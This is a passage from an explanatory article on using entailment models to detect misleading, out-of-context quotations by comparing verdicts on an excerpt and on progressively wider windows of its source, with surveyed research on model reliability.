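# Detecting misleading excerpts by comparing entailment verdicts on the excerpt and on wider windows of text

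## The claim, the excerpt and the text around it

Quoting out of context means repeating an author's words accurately while leaving out nearby text that would change what a reader takes from them. Comparing the quotation with the source letter by letter therefore finds no error. Entailment models, used in research on automatic fact-checking, estimate whether one piece of text supports another. A fact-checker can run such a model on the quotation alone and then on the quotation with the sentences around it. If the result changes, the quotation may leave out important context.

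The following four sentences, from an invented report of a drug trial, show the problem:

(1) "The first analysis looked only at the raw figures."

(2) "Patients given the drug left hospital two days earlier."

(3) "Once age was taken into account, the difference disappeared."

(4) "The trial ran at six hospitals."

Suppose a writer quotes sentence 2 from a source to support the statement "The drug shortens hospital stays". The statement is the *claim*, and the quoted passage is the *excerpt*. By itself, the excerpt looks like good evidence. But according to sentence 3, age accounts for the two days, so the trial gives no reason to credit the drug. Sentence 1 is a weaker warning, because many differences in raw figures remain after further analysis. Sentence 4 is irrelevant to the claim.

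A *window* is the excerpt plus a stated amount of the text before and after it. Here, a window of one sentence on each side covers sentences 1 to 3, and a slightly wider one covers the whole passage.

### What an entailment model computes

An entailment model takes two texts: a *premise*, which serves as evidence, and a claim, which researchers usually call the hypothesis. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines three possible relations between them. The relation is entailment if a reader can infer the claim from the premise, contradiction if a reader can infer the claim's negation, and neutral otherwise. For example, a premise about two women hugging entails the claim that two women are showing affection. A premise about musicians performing is neutral toward the claim that the musicians are famous, because they may or may not be.

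Models learn these relations from large sets of labelled pairs. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced one widely used set. Crowd workers read a short description of a scene, which served as the premise, and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels. The premises averaged 14.1 tokens (words or pieces of words), about the length of a single sentence. Workers could assume that a dog in the description and a dog in the hypothesis were the same dog. Training on such pairs plausibly encourages a model to treat "the drug" in sentence 2 and "the drug" in the claim as the same drug, with no evidence beyond the matching words.

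For each pair the model gives three probabilities, which add up to one:

*p*(entailment) + *p*(neutral) + *p*(contradiction) = 1

A *verdict* is the label that a stated rule assigns to these probabilities. The simplest rule picks the label with the highest probability. Another counts the claim as supported only if the entailment probability reaches a set threshold. For the same model outputs, the choice of rule can determine whether extra text changes the verdict. For example, with invented probabilities of 0.52 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.08 for contradiction, the first rule gives "entailment", while the second, with a threshold of 0.7, gives "not supported". If extra text changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.08, the first verdict changes to "neutral" and the second stays the same.

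Many applications need to know only whether the text supports a claim. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic methods for finding factual inconsistencies, converts the annotations of 11 datasets to two labels, so a claim counts as inconsistent whether the evidence refutes it or leaves it open. This is convenient for the drug example. Given sentences 1 to 3, one careful reader might call the claim neutral, because the trial no longer shows an effect either way. Another might call it contradicted, because a difference that vanishes on adjustment is some evidence against an effect. With two labels, both would call the claim inconsistent, because those sentences don't support it.

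*TRUE* also measures consistency only against the supplied text, not outside knowledge. An entailment verdict on sentence 2 can therefore be correct for that sentence but misleading about the report that contains it.

More text can undo an entailment only under a loose definition of entailment. In *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test suite for negation, a premise entails a claim only if the claim must be true whenever the premise is, so adding another true statement to the premise cannot undo the entailment. By this definition, sentence 2 never entailed the claim, because patients can leave hospital early for reasons unrelated to a drug. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) describes a looser definition, under which a premise entails what a person would typically infer from it. Further text can change such inferences, and most people would accept the claim after reading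 sentence 2 and drop it after reading sentence 3. Comparing verdicts across windows makes sense largely because entailment models learn something like this looser relation.

The strict definition is no obstacle when the surrounding text shows that the source never asserted the quoted words, for example because they were a joke or a view that the author goes on to reject. The excerpt is then a premise that the source does not offer as true.

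### Answering questions from excerpts

A person with the whole trial report open can read on to sentence 3. If the work passes through several people, or several calls to a language model, and the later ones receive only the excerpt, they can't see that sentence.

Some systems narrow the text on purpose. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) broke questions about scientific papers into smaller tasks for a language model. To describe the placebo in a medical trial, for example, a minimal version first finds the most relevant section of the paper and then answers from that section. By repeatedly finding the step that failed and refining it, they raised accuracy on the placebo task from 25% to 65%. They attributed most of the benefit of such decompositions to better use of long texts. A check for lost context has to be weighed against these advantages of narrowing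 the text.

Later steps also use earlier answers. In *MoNaCo* (2025), a collection of questions that require many documents, the answers to one step fill blanks in the next. For example, after one step returns a list of French kings, the next step's questions name each king. Reusing answers this way would cause an error in the drug example. If "Does the drug shorten hospital stays?" is answered from sentence 2, a later question might be how much money the shorter stays would save, with no mention of the age adjustment.

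An experiment by the research organisation Ought (2020), with people in place of models, shows how a short quotation can mislead a careful judge. Experts read whole film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote true and false claims about them. They backed each claim with subclaims and quotes from the review, and a different expert added quotes meant to rebut them. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold.

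Among the false claims that judges accepted, the researchers noticed a pattern that they wrote as a pair of probabilities. With *S* for the claim, *q* for the quote and *t* for the full text:

*P*(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but *P*(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

A misleading quote, read alone, makes a claim more likely than not, but the full text makes it very unlikely. One such claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats", by which the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. Elsewhere, the reviewer indicates that one of them is a college graduate.

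The rebutting expert could not easily fit the correction into a 200-character quote. Sometimes about 300 characters would have been enough, but sometimes the relevant remarks were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000. A window around the quote would fix the first kind of case but could miss the second. The evidence is limited, since ambiguous or figurative quotes contributed to only three of the nine false claims that got through in an exploratory study of 49 arguments. Still, the two inequalities describe very well what the check is meant to detect. The check replaces the judge with an entailment model and the full text with a window.

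Software now excerpts text at scale. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies "deep research" systems, in which several language-model agents search the web and write a long report with citations. One agent reduces web pages to summaries and snippets, another writes notes from that material, and an orchestrator assembles the final text. The paper compares this arrangement to a game of telephone. An agent late in the chain may be working from a sentence without ever having received the text around it.

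### Incomplete excerpts and misleading ones

An excerpt can suffer from its isolation in two quite different ways, and confusing them makes the results of any check hard to interpret.

An *incomplete* excerpt lacks something that a reader needs to understand it. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, give the example "He served as its CEO from 2006-2010", offered as evidence that John Smith ran Company X. A reader can't tell from that sentence who "he" is or which company "its" refers to. Their system, which traces unsupported statements in machine-written text, selects individual sentences as evidence, but it avoids this problem by passing on the full passage when a sentence comes from an original source. A missing connection between sentences causes a similar problem. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, a study of summaries copied entirely from an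 article's text, show one that opens with "But they do leave their trash". The article was about climbers on Mount Everest, but a reader of the summary can't tell who "they" are or what "but" contrasts with.

A *misleading* excerpt makes sense on its own, but the text around it withdraws or limits the point it seems to make. Sentence 2 of the drug report is an example. (It is also slightly incomplete, since "earlier" needs a comparison, but most readers will automatically assume a comparison with untreated patients.) *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes a real case. A language model was asked about the right to property under the Indian constitution, and it quoted a web page as saying that this is a legal right and not a fundamental one. The page was a multiple-choice exercise, and the quoted words were one of the statements that students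 had to assess as correct or incorrect. The statement may well be true, but its appearance in an exam question is no evidence for it. Worledge and colleagues found few imprecise citations in answers built from word-for-word quotes, and all of them had this fault.

An incomplete excerpt is the less dangerous of the two because readers can usually see that something is missing. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) relied on this. Its system, GopherCite, backed each answer with a quote, and a constraint on the model's output could force the quote to match the source exactly. Human raters then judged from the quote and the document's title whether the answer was supported. They were told to mark an answer as unsupported if they needed any extra information to be convinced. That rule should catch "He served as its CEO", but it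 gives raters no reason to reject sentence 2, which seems to need no extra information.

Menick and colleagues acknowledge that quotations can be misleading or cherry-picked. In their example, a quote from a study may convince a reader who does not know that several other studies failed to replicate it. If those failures are reported only in other papers, widening the window within the quoted study cannot reveal them.

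Checking whether the source entails the excerpt is a weak way to detect misleading excerpts, because the source contains the excerpt word for word. Hirsch and colleagues use a single test of this kind on extracted snippets, with the source document as premise, and label a snippet that fails "snippet missing context". Zhang and colleagues point out that, on the formal definition, a source still entails an extract with a dangling pronoun or one that gives a false impression through what it selects. The article entailed one of their summaries even though the summary could leave readers believing that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest.

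Whether an excerpt misleads depends on the claim it is used to support. Sentence 2 is fair evidence that patients on the drug went home sooner, but poor evidence that the drug was the reason. *Context loss* is therefore the removal of surrounding text that a careful reader needs to judge whether the excerpt supports the claim. Both kinds of excerpt can involve context loss, but restoring the missing text should move their verdicts in opposite directions. Restoring the text around "He served as its CEO" should raise the support for the claim about John Smith, while restoring sentence 3 should lower the support for the claim about the drug.

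### Altered quotes in headlines

In journalism, contextomy means quoting people out of context in a way that alters their meaning. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector for one form of it in Korean news. In one example, a financial expert had warned that the country might end up like Greece if it did not keep its public finances healthy. The headline dropped the condition and put quotation marks around a flat prediction that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon. Song and colleagues call such a quote contextomized, and call a headline quote modified when it changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

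Their system turns each quote into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Training moves a headline quote's vector closer to that of its best match in the article body and away from those of the other quotes there. A classifier then compares the headline quote with the nearest body quote. On 1,600 labelled articles, 814 contextomized and 786 modified, the system reached an F1 score of 0.77 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A standard language model trained directly on the task reached 0.754, so the special training improved the score slightly.

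Song and colleagues compare a quote's wording in the headline with its wording in the body and ask whether the rewording preserved the meaning, which is a different test from widening a window. They excluded every article whose body repeated the headline quote exactly, reasoning that simple text matching can find those. A word-for-word quote with a missing neighbour, such as sentence 2, is among the cases they excluded, so the score of 0.77 doesn't show how often such a quote could be detected.

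### The check, and three views of it

For excerpts that match their source, the proposed check runs the entailment model twice on the same claim, first with the excerpt as premise and then with a wider window of text. A difference between the two verdicts, called a *verdict flip*, counts as a sign of context loss.

For the drug report, the check should find that sentence 2 alone entails the claim, but that the text no longer entails it once sentence 3 is added. But text unrelated to the claim can also shift a model's probabilities, so adding sentence 4 might flip a close verdict. A flip on an excerpt that represents its source fairly is a *false alarm*, and the value of the check depends heavily on how common false alarms are.

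Views differ on how much text an entailment model should receive. One view is that a flip in the verdict reveals lost context, because the claim stayed fixed and only the text around the excerpt changed. The opposing view is that entailment models should judge only short passages, so a verdict on a wide window is a poor standard for correcting a verdict on a sentence. An intermediate view is that the window should grow only as far as the claim needs, which here means just far enough to reach sentence 3.

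## The view that a changed verdict reveals lost context

The case for trusting a verdict flip is that the check works like a controlled experiment. The claim, the model and the decision rule stay the same, and both premises contain the excerpt word for word. Only the surrounding text differs, so the surrounding text must have caused the change. (This assumes a model that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model that samples its answers would need its randomness turned off.)

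Comparing the two verdicts also removes much of the bias that comes from a claim's wording, because the wording will probably affect the model's verdict in the same way with either premise. The basic comparison also needs no training set of misleading quotes, whereas Song and colleagues had to build a labelled dataset for their headline detector.

Comparing verdicts also separates harmful omissions from harmless ones. Every excerpt leaves something out, usually without harm. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, propose that missing context is a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. One of their examples is "John Smith supports government regulations", which omits that Smith was speaking on a podcast about electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find him opposing regulation in healthcare and wrongly call the claim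 false. Another example mentions "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped George W. Bush become president. Only one court fits that description, so omitting its name does no harm. A person judging by appearances would probably accept the first sentence because it looks complete and reject the second because it doesn't name the court.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested this idea by adding context to the claim, whereas the check adds it to the evidence. They wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched the web separately for evidence on each version, and compared the verdicts. Across four methods of extracting claims and two search engines, 6.5% to 8.2% of claims lost their support in the fuller version, and 4.4% to 5.9% gained support. Some of those changes may only reflect different search results. The check avoids that problem because all its evidence comes from one source.

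### Nested windows

Number the sentences of the source, and let the excerpt run from sentence *i* to sentence *j*. Then define

*W*ₖ = sentences *i* − *k* to *j* + *k*

*W*₀ is the excerpt itself, *W*₁ adds one sentence on either side, *W*₂ adds two, and so on up to the whole paragraph or section. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write out the claim and keep its wording fixed.
2. Build the windows, with every sentence in its original order.
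3. Give each window to the model as a single premise, without cutting it up, and record the three probabilities.
4. Compare the result for each wider window with the result for *W*₀.

Because each window contains the one before it, the first change in verdict also shows a reviewer where to look. If the verdict is the same for the excerpt and *W*₁ but changes at *W*₂, the reviewer can start with the two sentences that *W*₂ added.

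Quotes often cover only part of a sentence. In the quote-based answers that Worledge and colleagues studied, the average quote was 14.5 words long. When a quote is only part of a sentence, a separate step before *W*₁ should add the rest of that sentence, since the missing part may be something like "The minister denied that".

For the drug report, the excerpt is sentence 2, *W*₁ is sentences 1 to 3, and *W*₂ is the whole passage. With invented probabilities, the results might look like this:

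| Window | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Most probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *W*₀ | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | entailment |
| *W*₁ | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.28 | neutral |
| *W*₂ | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.26 | neutral |

### Hard and soft flips

A *hard flip* is a change of label, such as the change from entailment to neutral at *W*₁ in the table. A *soft flip* is a large enough fall in a score, whether or not the label changes. Writing *e* for the entailment probability, the simplest measure of the fall is

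*D*ₖ = *e*(*W*₀) − *e*(*W*ₖ)

Another measure uses the margin between entailment and contradiction. With *c* for the contradiction probability,

*M*ₖ = [*e*(*W*₀) − *c*(*W*₀)] − [*e*(*W*ₖ) − *c*(*W*ₖ)]

In the drug example, *D*₁ is 0.65 and *M*₁ is 0.91. *M*₁ is larger because it also includes the rise in the probability of contradiction. If 0.3 of the probability moves from entailment to neutral, *D* and *M* are both 0.3. If it moves to contradiction instead, *D* is still 0.3 but *M* is 0.6. The margin therefore suits a user who worries most about quotes that the rest of the source contradicts.

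Hard flips are easy to explain but ignore the size of a change. A fall in the entailment score from 0.51 to 0.48 can change the label, while a fall from 0.98 to 0.55 does not, even though the added text had a much larger effect in the second case. Soft flips account for the size of the change but require someone to choose a threshold.

They also assume that the entailment probability measures strength of support. *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (2024) sets a similar requirement for scores of causal strength, which should rise when a supporting fact is added and fall when a defeating one is added. Entailment models don't necessarily meet this requirement, because they are usually trained to pick the right label, and a model can do that well without its probabilities reflecting the strength of the evidence.

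### Why added text can cancel a verdict

In classical logic, as under the strict definition of entailment, extra premises never cancel a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) calls this property monotony. With Σ for the original premises, Σ′ for any added ones and φ for a conclusion,

if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ φ

Even an added premise that contradicts the others cancels nothing, because in classical logic every conclusion follows from inconsistent premises.

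A strictly deductive model could move from neutral to entailment as the window grew, since extra premises can supply a missing step. But it could never lose an entailment if the excerpt and the added sentences were simply a growing list of premises. A misleading excerpt does produce that loss, which has four possible explanations: the inference was defeasible, the author never asserted the quoted words, a word in the excerpt refers to something unexpected, or the model made a mistake.

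An inference is *defeasible* if it is reasonable but may have to be withdrawn in light of more information. For example, wet streets suggest that it has rained, until someone learns that the street cleaners came today and the roofs are dry. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), a group of people sitting around a rectangular table might well be having a work meeting, but this becomes much less likely if they are toddlers. The drug claim fails in the same way once a reader reaches sentence 3.

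Sometimes the author quotes or imagines a statement without asserting it. Suppose an excerpt reads "The bridge can carry forty-tonne lorries". If the sentence before it is "The builder's brochure describes the bridge as follows", the author is only reporting the statement. If the sentence before it is "Imagine that the repairs had gone ahead", the author is supposing it. If the sentence after it is "Our tests showed otherwise", the author is denying it. The exam question that Worledge and colleagues found is another example. These changes of verdict don't violate monotonicity, because the wider window changes what the excerpt can be taken to assert. With the brochure sentence included, for example, the text asserts only that the brochure says the bridge can carry the lorries.

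Wider context can also change what an excerpt's words seem to refer to. *Indefeasible Semantics and Defeasible Pragmatics* treats the interpretation of pronouns across sentences as a preference that further facts can overturn, unlike the rules of grammar. Many readers of the excerpt "The minister met her deputy on Monday. She resigned the next day" will assume that the minister resigned. If the next sentence is "The minister named a new deputy that evening", they will conclude that the deputy did. An excerpt can also leave out the date or population that a claim is about. "Unemployment has fallen to 4%" seems current without the previous sentence, "The newspapers of 1999 were cheerful", and "The treatment halved the death rate" seems to be about human patients if the previous sentence, which mentions mice, is missing.

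Finally, the model may be wrong. For example, the sentence "The hospitals did not charge for meals" has no bearing on the drug claim, but the word "not" might lead a model to predict contradiction. A model can also wrongly find entailment in the excerpt and then correctly find none in the window. In that case the verdict changes because of the first error, and the surrounding text may not have weakened the support for the claim.

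Such mistakes are not rare. When Metropolitansky and Larson checked whether claims followed from their source sentences, an off-the-shelf entailment model disagreed with the researchers' labels in 32 of 80 cases in one configuration and 12 in another. A prompted language model disagreed in five.

### What each kind of flip suggests

The labels before and after a flip give some idea of which explanation applies. The philosopher John Pollock, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* summarises, distinguished two ways to defeat an inference. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. For example, if an object looks red, learning that all the light in the room is red undercuts the inference that the object is red, but doesn't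 suggest that it is another colour.

A change from entailment to contradiction suggests that the added text rebuts or denies the claim. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) includes the claim that a woman is getting a strike at bowling, followed by a statement that her ball fell in the gutter first. An excerpt that left out the second statement would mislead readers about the result.

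A change from entailment to neutral suggests that the wider text removes the support for the claim without supporting the opposite. The age adjustment in the drug report has this effect, and so does the discovery that the author was only quoting a brochure. Such an excerpt may be just as misleading as one that the source contradicts, but a user who counts only changes to contradiction will miss it.

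A flip from neutral to entailment points to an incomplete excerpt, such as the sentence about the unnamed chief executive, and the remedy is to quote more. A check that reports every change as the same kind of warning would mix such cases with misleading ones, so it needs to record the direction. For soft flips the direction is the sign of *D*ₖ, which is negative when support grows. (The window can also move a verdict from contradiction to entailment. This might happen if someone quotes an objection as evidence against a claim, and the author answers the objection in the next sentence.)

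A verdict that flips can also flip back at a wider window. Suppose the drug report continued with "That adjustment contained an error, and correcting it restored the two-day difference". The verdicts would run from entailment to neutral and back to entailment. A check that stopped at sentence 3 would wrongly flag a fair excerpt as misleading, while one that compared only the excerpt with the whole report would find no change and miss that the evidence had been in dispute. A reviewer therefore needs the whole series of verdicts. However, a model whose verdicts are unstable can produce the same series, so a reversal is hard to interpret without reading the added sentences.

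### Whether models follow such changes

This requires models whose verdicts respond to the right sentences. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, created a large test of defeasible inference. They call an added sentence a *weakener* if a person would find the claim less likely after reading it, and a *strengthener* if more likely. For example, a fallen glass has probably broken, but a pile of laundry underneath makes this less likely. Crowd workers wrote more than 200,000 such sentences and were told not to contradict the premise or simply negate the claim.

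The researchers then trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model, to tell weakeners from strengtheners. On the part of the test built from image captions, it was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 83.6% for people. When it saw only the added sentence, without the premise or the claim, it was still right 65.1% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%, so part of its success must have come from clues in how people write weakeners. The test is also easier than the check in one important respect, because the model only had to choose between "weakener" and "strengthener" and never had to recognise that a sentence made no difference.

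*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) reports an experiment closer to the check. Researchers at the time worried that entailment models were hardly using the premise. A RoBERTa model that saw only the claims in a standard dataset picked the right label 70% of the time, because the crowd workers' wording revealed many of the labels. Adding the premise raised accuracy to 91%. A model that relied entirely on the claim's wording would give the same verdict for every window.

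To see whether the full model had this problem, Srikanth and Rudinger chose examples that a simpler model had already got right. The simpler model either saw no premise or looked only at words and short phrases. They kept the claim fixed and rewrote the premise by hand so that a different label became correct. There were 50 examples for each of the six possible changes of label. A second researcher then labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers, and the agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). RoBERTa, with no further training, gave the new correct label this often:

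| Correct label before the edit | Correct label after the edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

A model that looked only at words and short phrases scored 16% on the same 300 examples, so simple word clues can't explain the results. (Another 300 examples tested weakeners and strengtheners, with accuracies of about 75%. In those the researchers edited the claim, so they say less about the check.)

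The first two rows are encouraging for supporters of the check, because the model usually changed its verdict correctly when the premise stopped supporting the claim. The third row is much worse, and suggests that a model of this kind would often miss the support that context adds to an incomplete excerpt. But the experiment did not test the hardest part of the problem, which is sorting through surrounding text, because each premise was a single caption that the researchers rewrote. The correct label also changed in every example, so the experiment could not have detected a model that changed its verdict too readily.

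Later work that included irrelevant information had less encouraging results. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, gave 12 language models general rules with exceptions. For example, a model can infer from "Cats sleep in trees" and "A Wumox is a cat" that Wumoxes sleep in trees. Learning that cheetahs are cats that don't sleep in trees weakens the inference, while learning that dogs don't sleep in trees should change nothing. The best models reached an F1 score of only about 0.64. Models generally did better with strengthening information than with weakening information, and they had trouble recognising irrelevant facts. Both weaknesses matter for the check, because a model that overlooks weakening information misses misleading excerpts, and one that reacts to irrelevant facts raises false alarms.

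Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, revealed facts about invented objects one at a time and asked models after each whether a conclusion still held. In problems about general rules, GPT-5.1 almost never gave up a conclusion it had accepted. When a new fact defeated the conclusion, it answered correctly only 3.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B answered correctly 14.9% of the time, even though, when asked separately, it correctly labelled 85.1% of the same facts as weakening the conclusion. A user who looked only for hard flips would miss most of these cases. Looking for soft flips, where the entailment probability falls but the label stays the same, might catch some of them, but the experiment doesn't show whether the probability fell.

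These failures may overstate how hard the task is for the check. The models answered in a running conversation, after they had already given an answer, whereas the check scores each window in a separate run. Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points more accurate on confirming facts than on defeating ones, but the gap almost vanished when it could reason at length before answering.

Sadhu and colleagues also measured how often models wrongly changed their answers after an irrelevant fact was added, which is close to a false-alarm rate. In problems about branching hierarchies of categories, Llama-3.1-8B did so for 36% of irrelevant facts, while GPT-5.1 and Gemma-4-31B did so for fewer than 1%. A changed answer from Llama, the smallest of the three, would therefore be weak evidence that anything relevant had been added. The results for the two larger models show that such instability is avoidable,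 at least in short artificial statements where every fact has a clear role.

### The main objection

The controlled comparison shows that the added text caused the verdict to change, but not that it gave a good reason for the change. Critics can accept everything above about defeasible inference and still object that most changes will come from model error. A wide window usually contains many irrelevant sentences for each one that qualifies the excerpt, and longer premises may cause mistakes.

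Even a modest error rate could make most of the check's warnings false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 excerpts are misleading and the check catches 40 of them. If the verdict also changes for 10% of the 950 fair excerpts, the check produces 95 false alarms, and fewer than a third of its warnings are correct. Comparing several windows gives the verdict on each fair excerpt more chances to change.

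Some flips will also be correct but irrelevant. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* that longer documents often contain both information that agrees with a statement and information that conflicts with it. In their example, "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park", but the two sentences agree about where Jack is. If the drug claim said that the trial ran at five hospitals, a model might overlook the number when reading sentence 2 and then find a contradiction in sentence 4. The contradiction would be real but unrelated to whether the drug shortens hospital stays. Limiting each claim to a single point would prevent many such cases.

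A supporter of the check can reply that a changed verdict can be used to choose which excerpts a person should review, without settling whether they are misleading. The series of windows shows which sentences to read first. In the drug example, the review would take a few seconds. But this works only if false alarms are rare enough that someone will read every flagged excerpt.

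## The view that entailment models should judge short passages only

When the verdicts on the excerpt and the wider window differ, critics of the check would trust the one on the excerpt, though a reviewer will probably trust the other because it covers more of the source. Entailment models learn from premises of a sentence or two, so their verdicts on a paragraph or a section may well be less reliable. The verdicts could therefore differ because of a weakness in the model, even though the excerpt is fair.

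### Short premises in training, long ones in use

Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, measured the premises in five datasets that are popular for training entailment models:

| Dataset | Average premise, in tokens | Middle 80% of premises |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17 | 9 to 27 |
| MNLI | 28 | 9 to 50 |
| VitaminC | 43 | 19 to 72 |
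| FEVER | 48 | 21 to 82 |
| ANLI | 80 | 53 to 111 |

(SNLI is the 2015 dataset of scene descriptions. Its average was 14.1 tokens in the first section because token counts depend on how the software splits words.)

The documents people want to check are much longer. Premises averaged 679 tokens in a collection of news articles with summaries and 2,409 tokens in a collection of contracts.

A rough calculation shows how soon the check leaves the range of the training data. Sentences in those documents averaged about 30 tokens. If the excerpt is one sentence, the window *W*ₖ contains 2*k* + 1 sentences, so its length in tokens is about

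*L*ₖ ≈ 30(2*k* + 1)

The excerpt has about 30 tokens, which is typical of the training data. *W*₁ has about 90, more than the average premise in any of the five datasets. *W*₂ has about 150, which is longer than at least 90% of premises even in ANLI.

Widening the window changes the evidence, but it also makes the input less like the model's training data. Either change could alter the verdict, which weakens the analogy between this method and a controlled experiment.

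### Cutting articles into smaller premises

Early attempts to use whole news articles as premises worked poorly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, cite one in which an entailment model judged whether summaries were consistent with their articles and was right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. They suspected that the premises were too long and tested this by splitting up the articles.

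The researchers used six datasets of news summaries that people had judged consistent or inconsistent with their articles. They gave an entailment model one piece of an article at a time as the premise, from a single sentence up to the whole article, and the summary or one of its sentences as the claim. A rule then combined the scores. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent summaries that a method accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

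A model trained only on MNLI, which covers several genres of English, scored 56.4% with whole articles and 73.5% with two-sentence pieces. These are the numbers that best support the critics, but they overstate the effect of premise length. The higher score also depended on splitting the summary into sentences and on a trained rule for combining the scores. With split summaries and one simple, untrained rule throughout, the effect is smaller but still large, as the MNLI column shows:

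| Premise | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Paragraph | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| Two sentences | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| One sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Adding VitaminC to the training data almost removed the effect. The four results in the last column are within a point of each other, and the whole article is narrowly the best premise. With the trained rule, two-sentence pieces did slightly better, at 74.7%, but there was no whole-article result to compare them with. Laban and colleagues still recommend single sentences.

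These results support only a narrower version of the critics' claim. Some entailment models handle wide windows badly, but one of the two models handled whole articles adequately. VitaminC may have trained that model to distinguish small differences in the evidence, because it includes Wikipedia edits that have opposite implications for the same claim. It can't have helped by supplying long premises, since its own premises average only 43 tokens. Anyone running the check needs to know whether their model can handle wide windows.

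However, the last column does not show that the check is reliable with the better model. Each method could use a different threshold for each dataset, whereas the check applies the same rule to windows of every length. If a model's entailment scores fall as premises get longer, a threshold fitted to long premises would compensate, but the check would count this as a series of flips. Balanced accuracy also averages two kinds of error, so a model could make different mistakes on short and long premises and still score about the same.

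### Length and the input limit

Schuster and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by training a model on all five datasets in the first table and giving it whole documents as single premises. Because scores fell as claims grew longer, they looked separately at 5,932 cases with claims of at most 20 tokens. The model did well on these even when the premise was much longer than those in its training data. Its performance fell sharply only for premises above about 400 tokens, close to the model's 512-token input limit.

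By the formula above, a window reaches 400 tokens at about *W*₆, which has six sentences on each side of the excerpt, so an ordinary paragraph fits easily. Schuster and colleagues conclude that a single whole premise should work well if the claim is short and the premise fits, because the model can then use each sentence to interpret the others. This conclusion supports the check, since it comes from work with an entailment model under much the same conditions.

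Shorter passages have a clear advantage beyond the limit. For short claims with premises of more than 512 tokens, the F1 score was 0.21 when the model received the document unsplit. It rose to 0.41 when the model scored each sentence separately and the strongest score decided the verdict. But software usually cuts off the end of an overlong premise, so some of the difference probably comes from evidence the model never received.

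*Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (Khan and T, 2026) shows how hard it is to notice that a model's input has been cut off. The paper studies Laya, a small public model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Laya takes in the question and the text together and returns a probability for each option, much as an entailment model does, though it is not one. Laya's standard version accepts 512 tokens and drops the rest without warning.

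Khan and T placed a short piece of evidence at different points in a long irrelevant text. When the evidence fell beyond the model's input limit, the model was right 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing (27.0%). Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not it had received the evidence, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have helped.

A cut of this kind can cause two errors in the check. If a long section comes before the excerpt, the excerpt may be cut off, and the verdict will probably flip for that reason alone. If the cut falls just after the excerpt, it may remove the sentence that qualifies the excerpt, and the verdict will stay the same when it should have changed. Counting the tokens before running the model prevents both errors.

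### Irrelevant text around unchanged evidence

If a window fits within the limit, the main worry is that irrelevant text will distract the model. Researchers have tested for this by adding irrelevant text to unchanged evidence and checking whether the answer changes. Of the experiments below, only the first used entailment models. The others used Laya or language models that generate text, so they can't show how often an entailment model would be distracted.

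In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), researchers appended tautologies (statements that are true whatever the facts) to texts in entailment pairs. The additions could not change the correct label, but accuracy fell significantly. Wrong "neutral" answers also made up a larger share of the models' errors. For three of the models, that share rose from 32–39% on ordinary pairs to 46–80% when the additions made the two texts very different in length.

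The researchers suggest that entailment models rely heavily on the words that the two texts share and predict "neutral" when the overlap is weak. Widening a window also weakens the overlap, because most of the added words do not appear in the claim. The models in that test are old, but the check would report a shift from entailment to neutral on an unchanged excerpt as lost context.

Text-generating models had a similar weakness. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, such as how far a neighbour rides to the bus station in a problem about buying fairground tickets. Of the problems a model could solve in their original form, it solved no more than 18% with each of the many sentences tried. The size of the numbers in the added sentence made little difference, but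 the wording it shared with the problem mattered.
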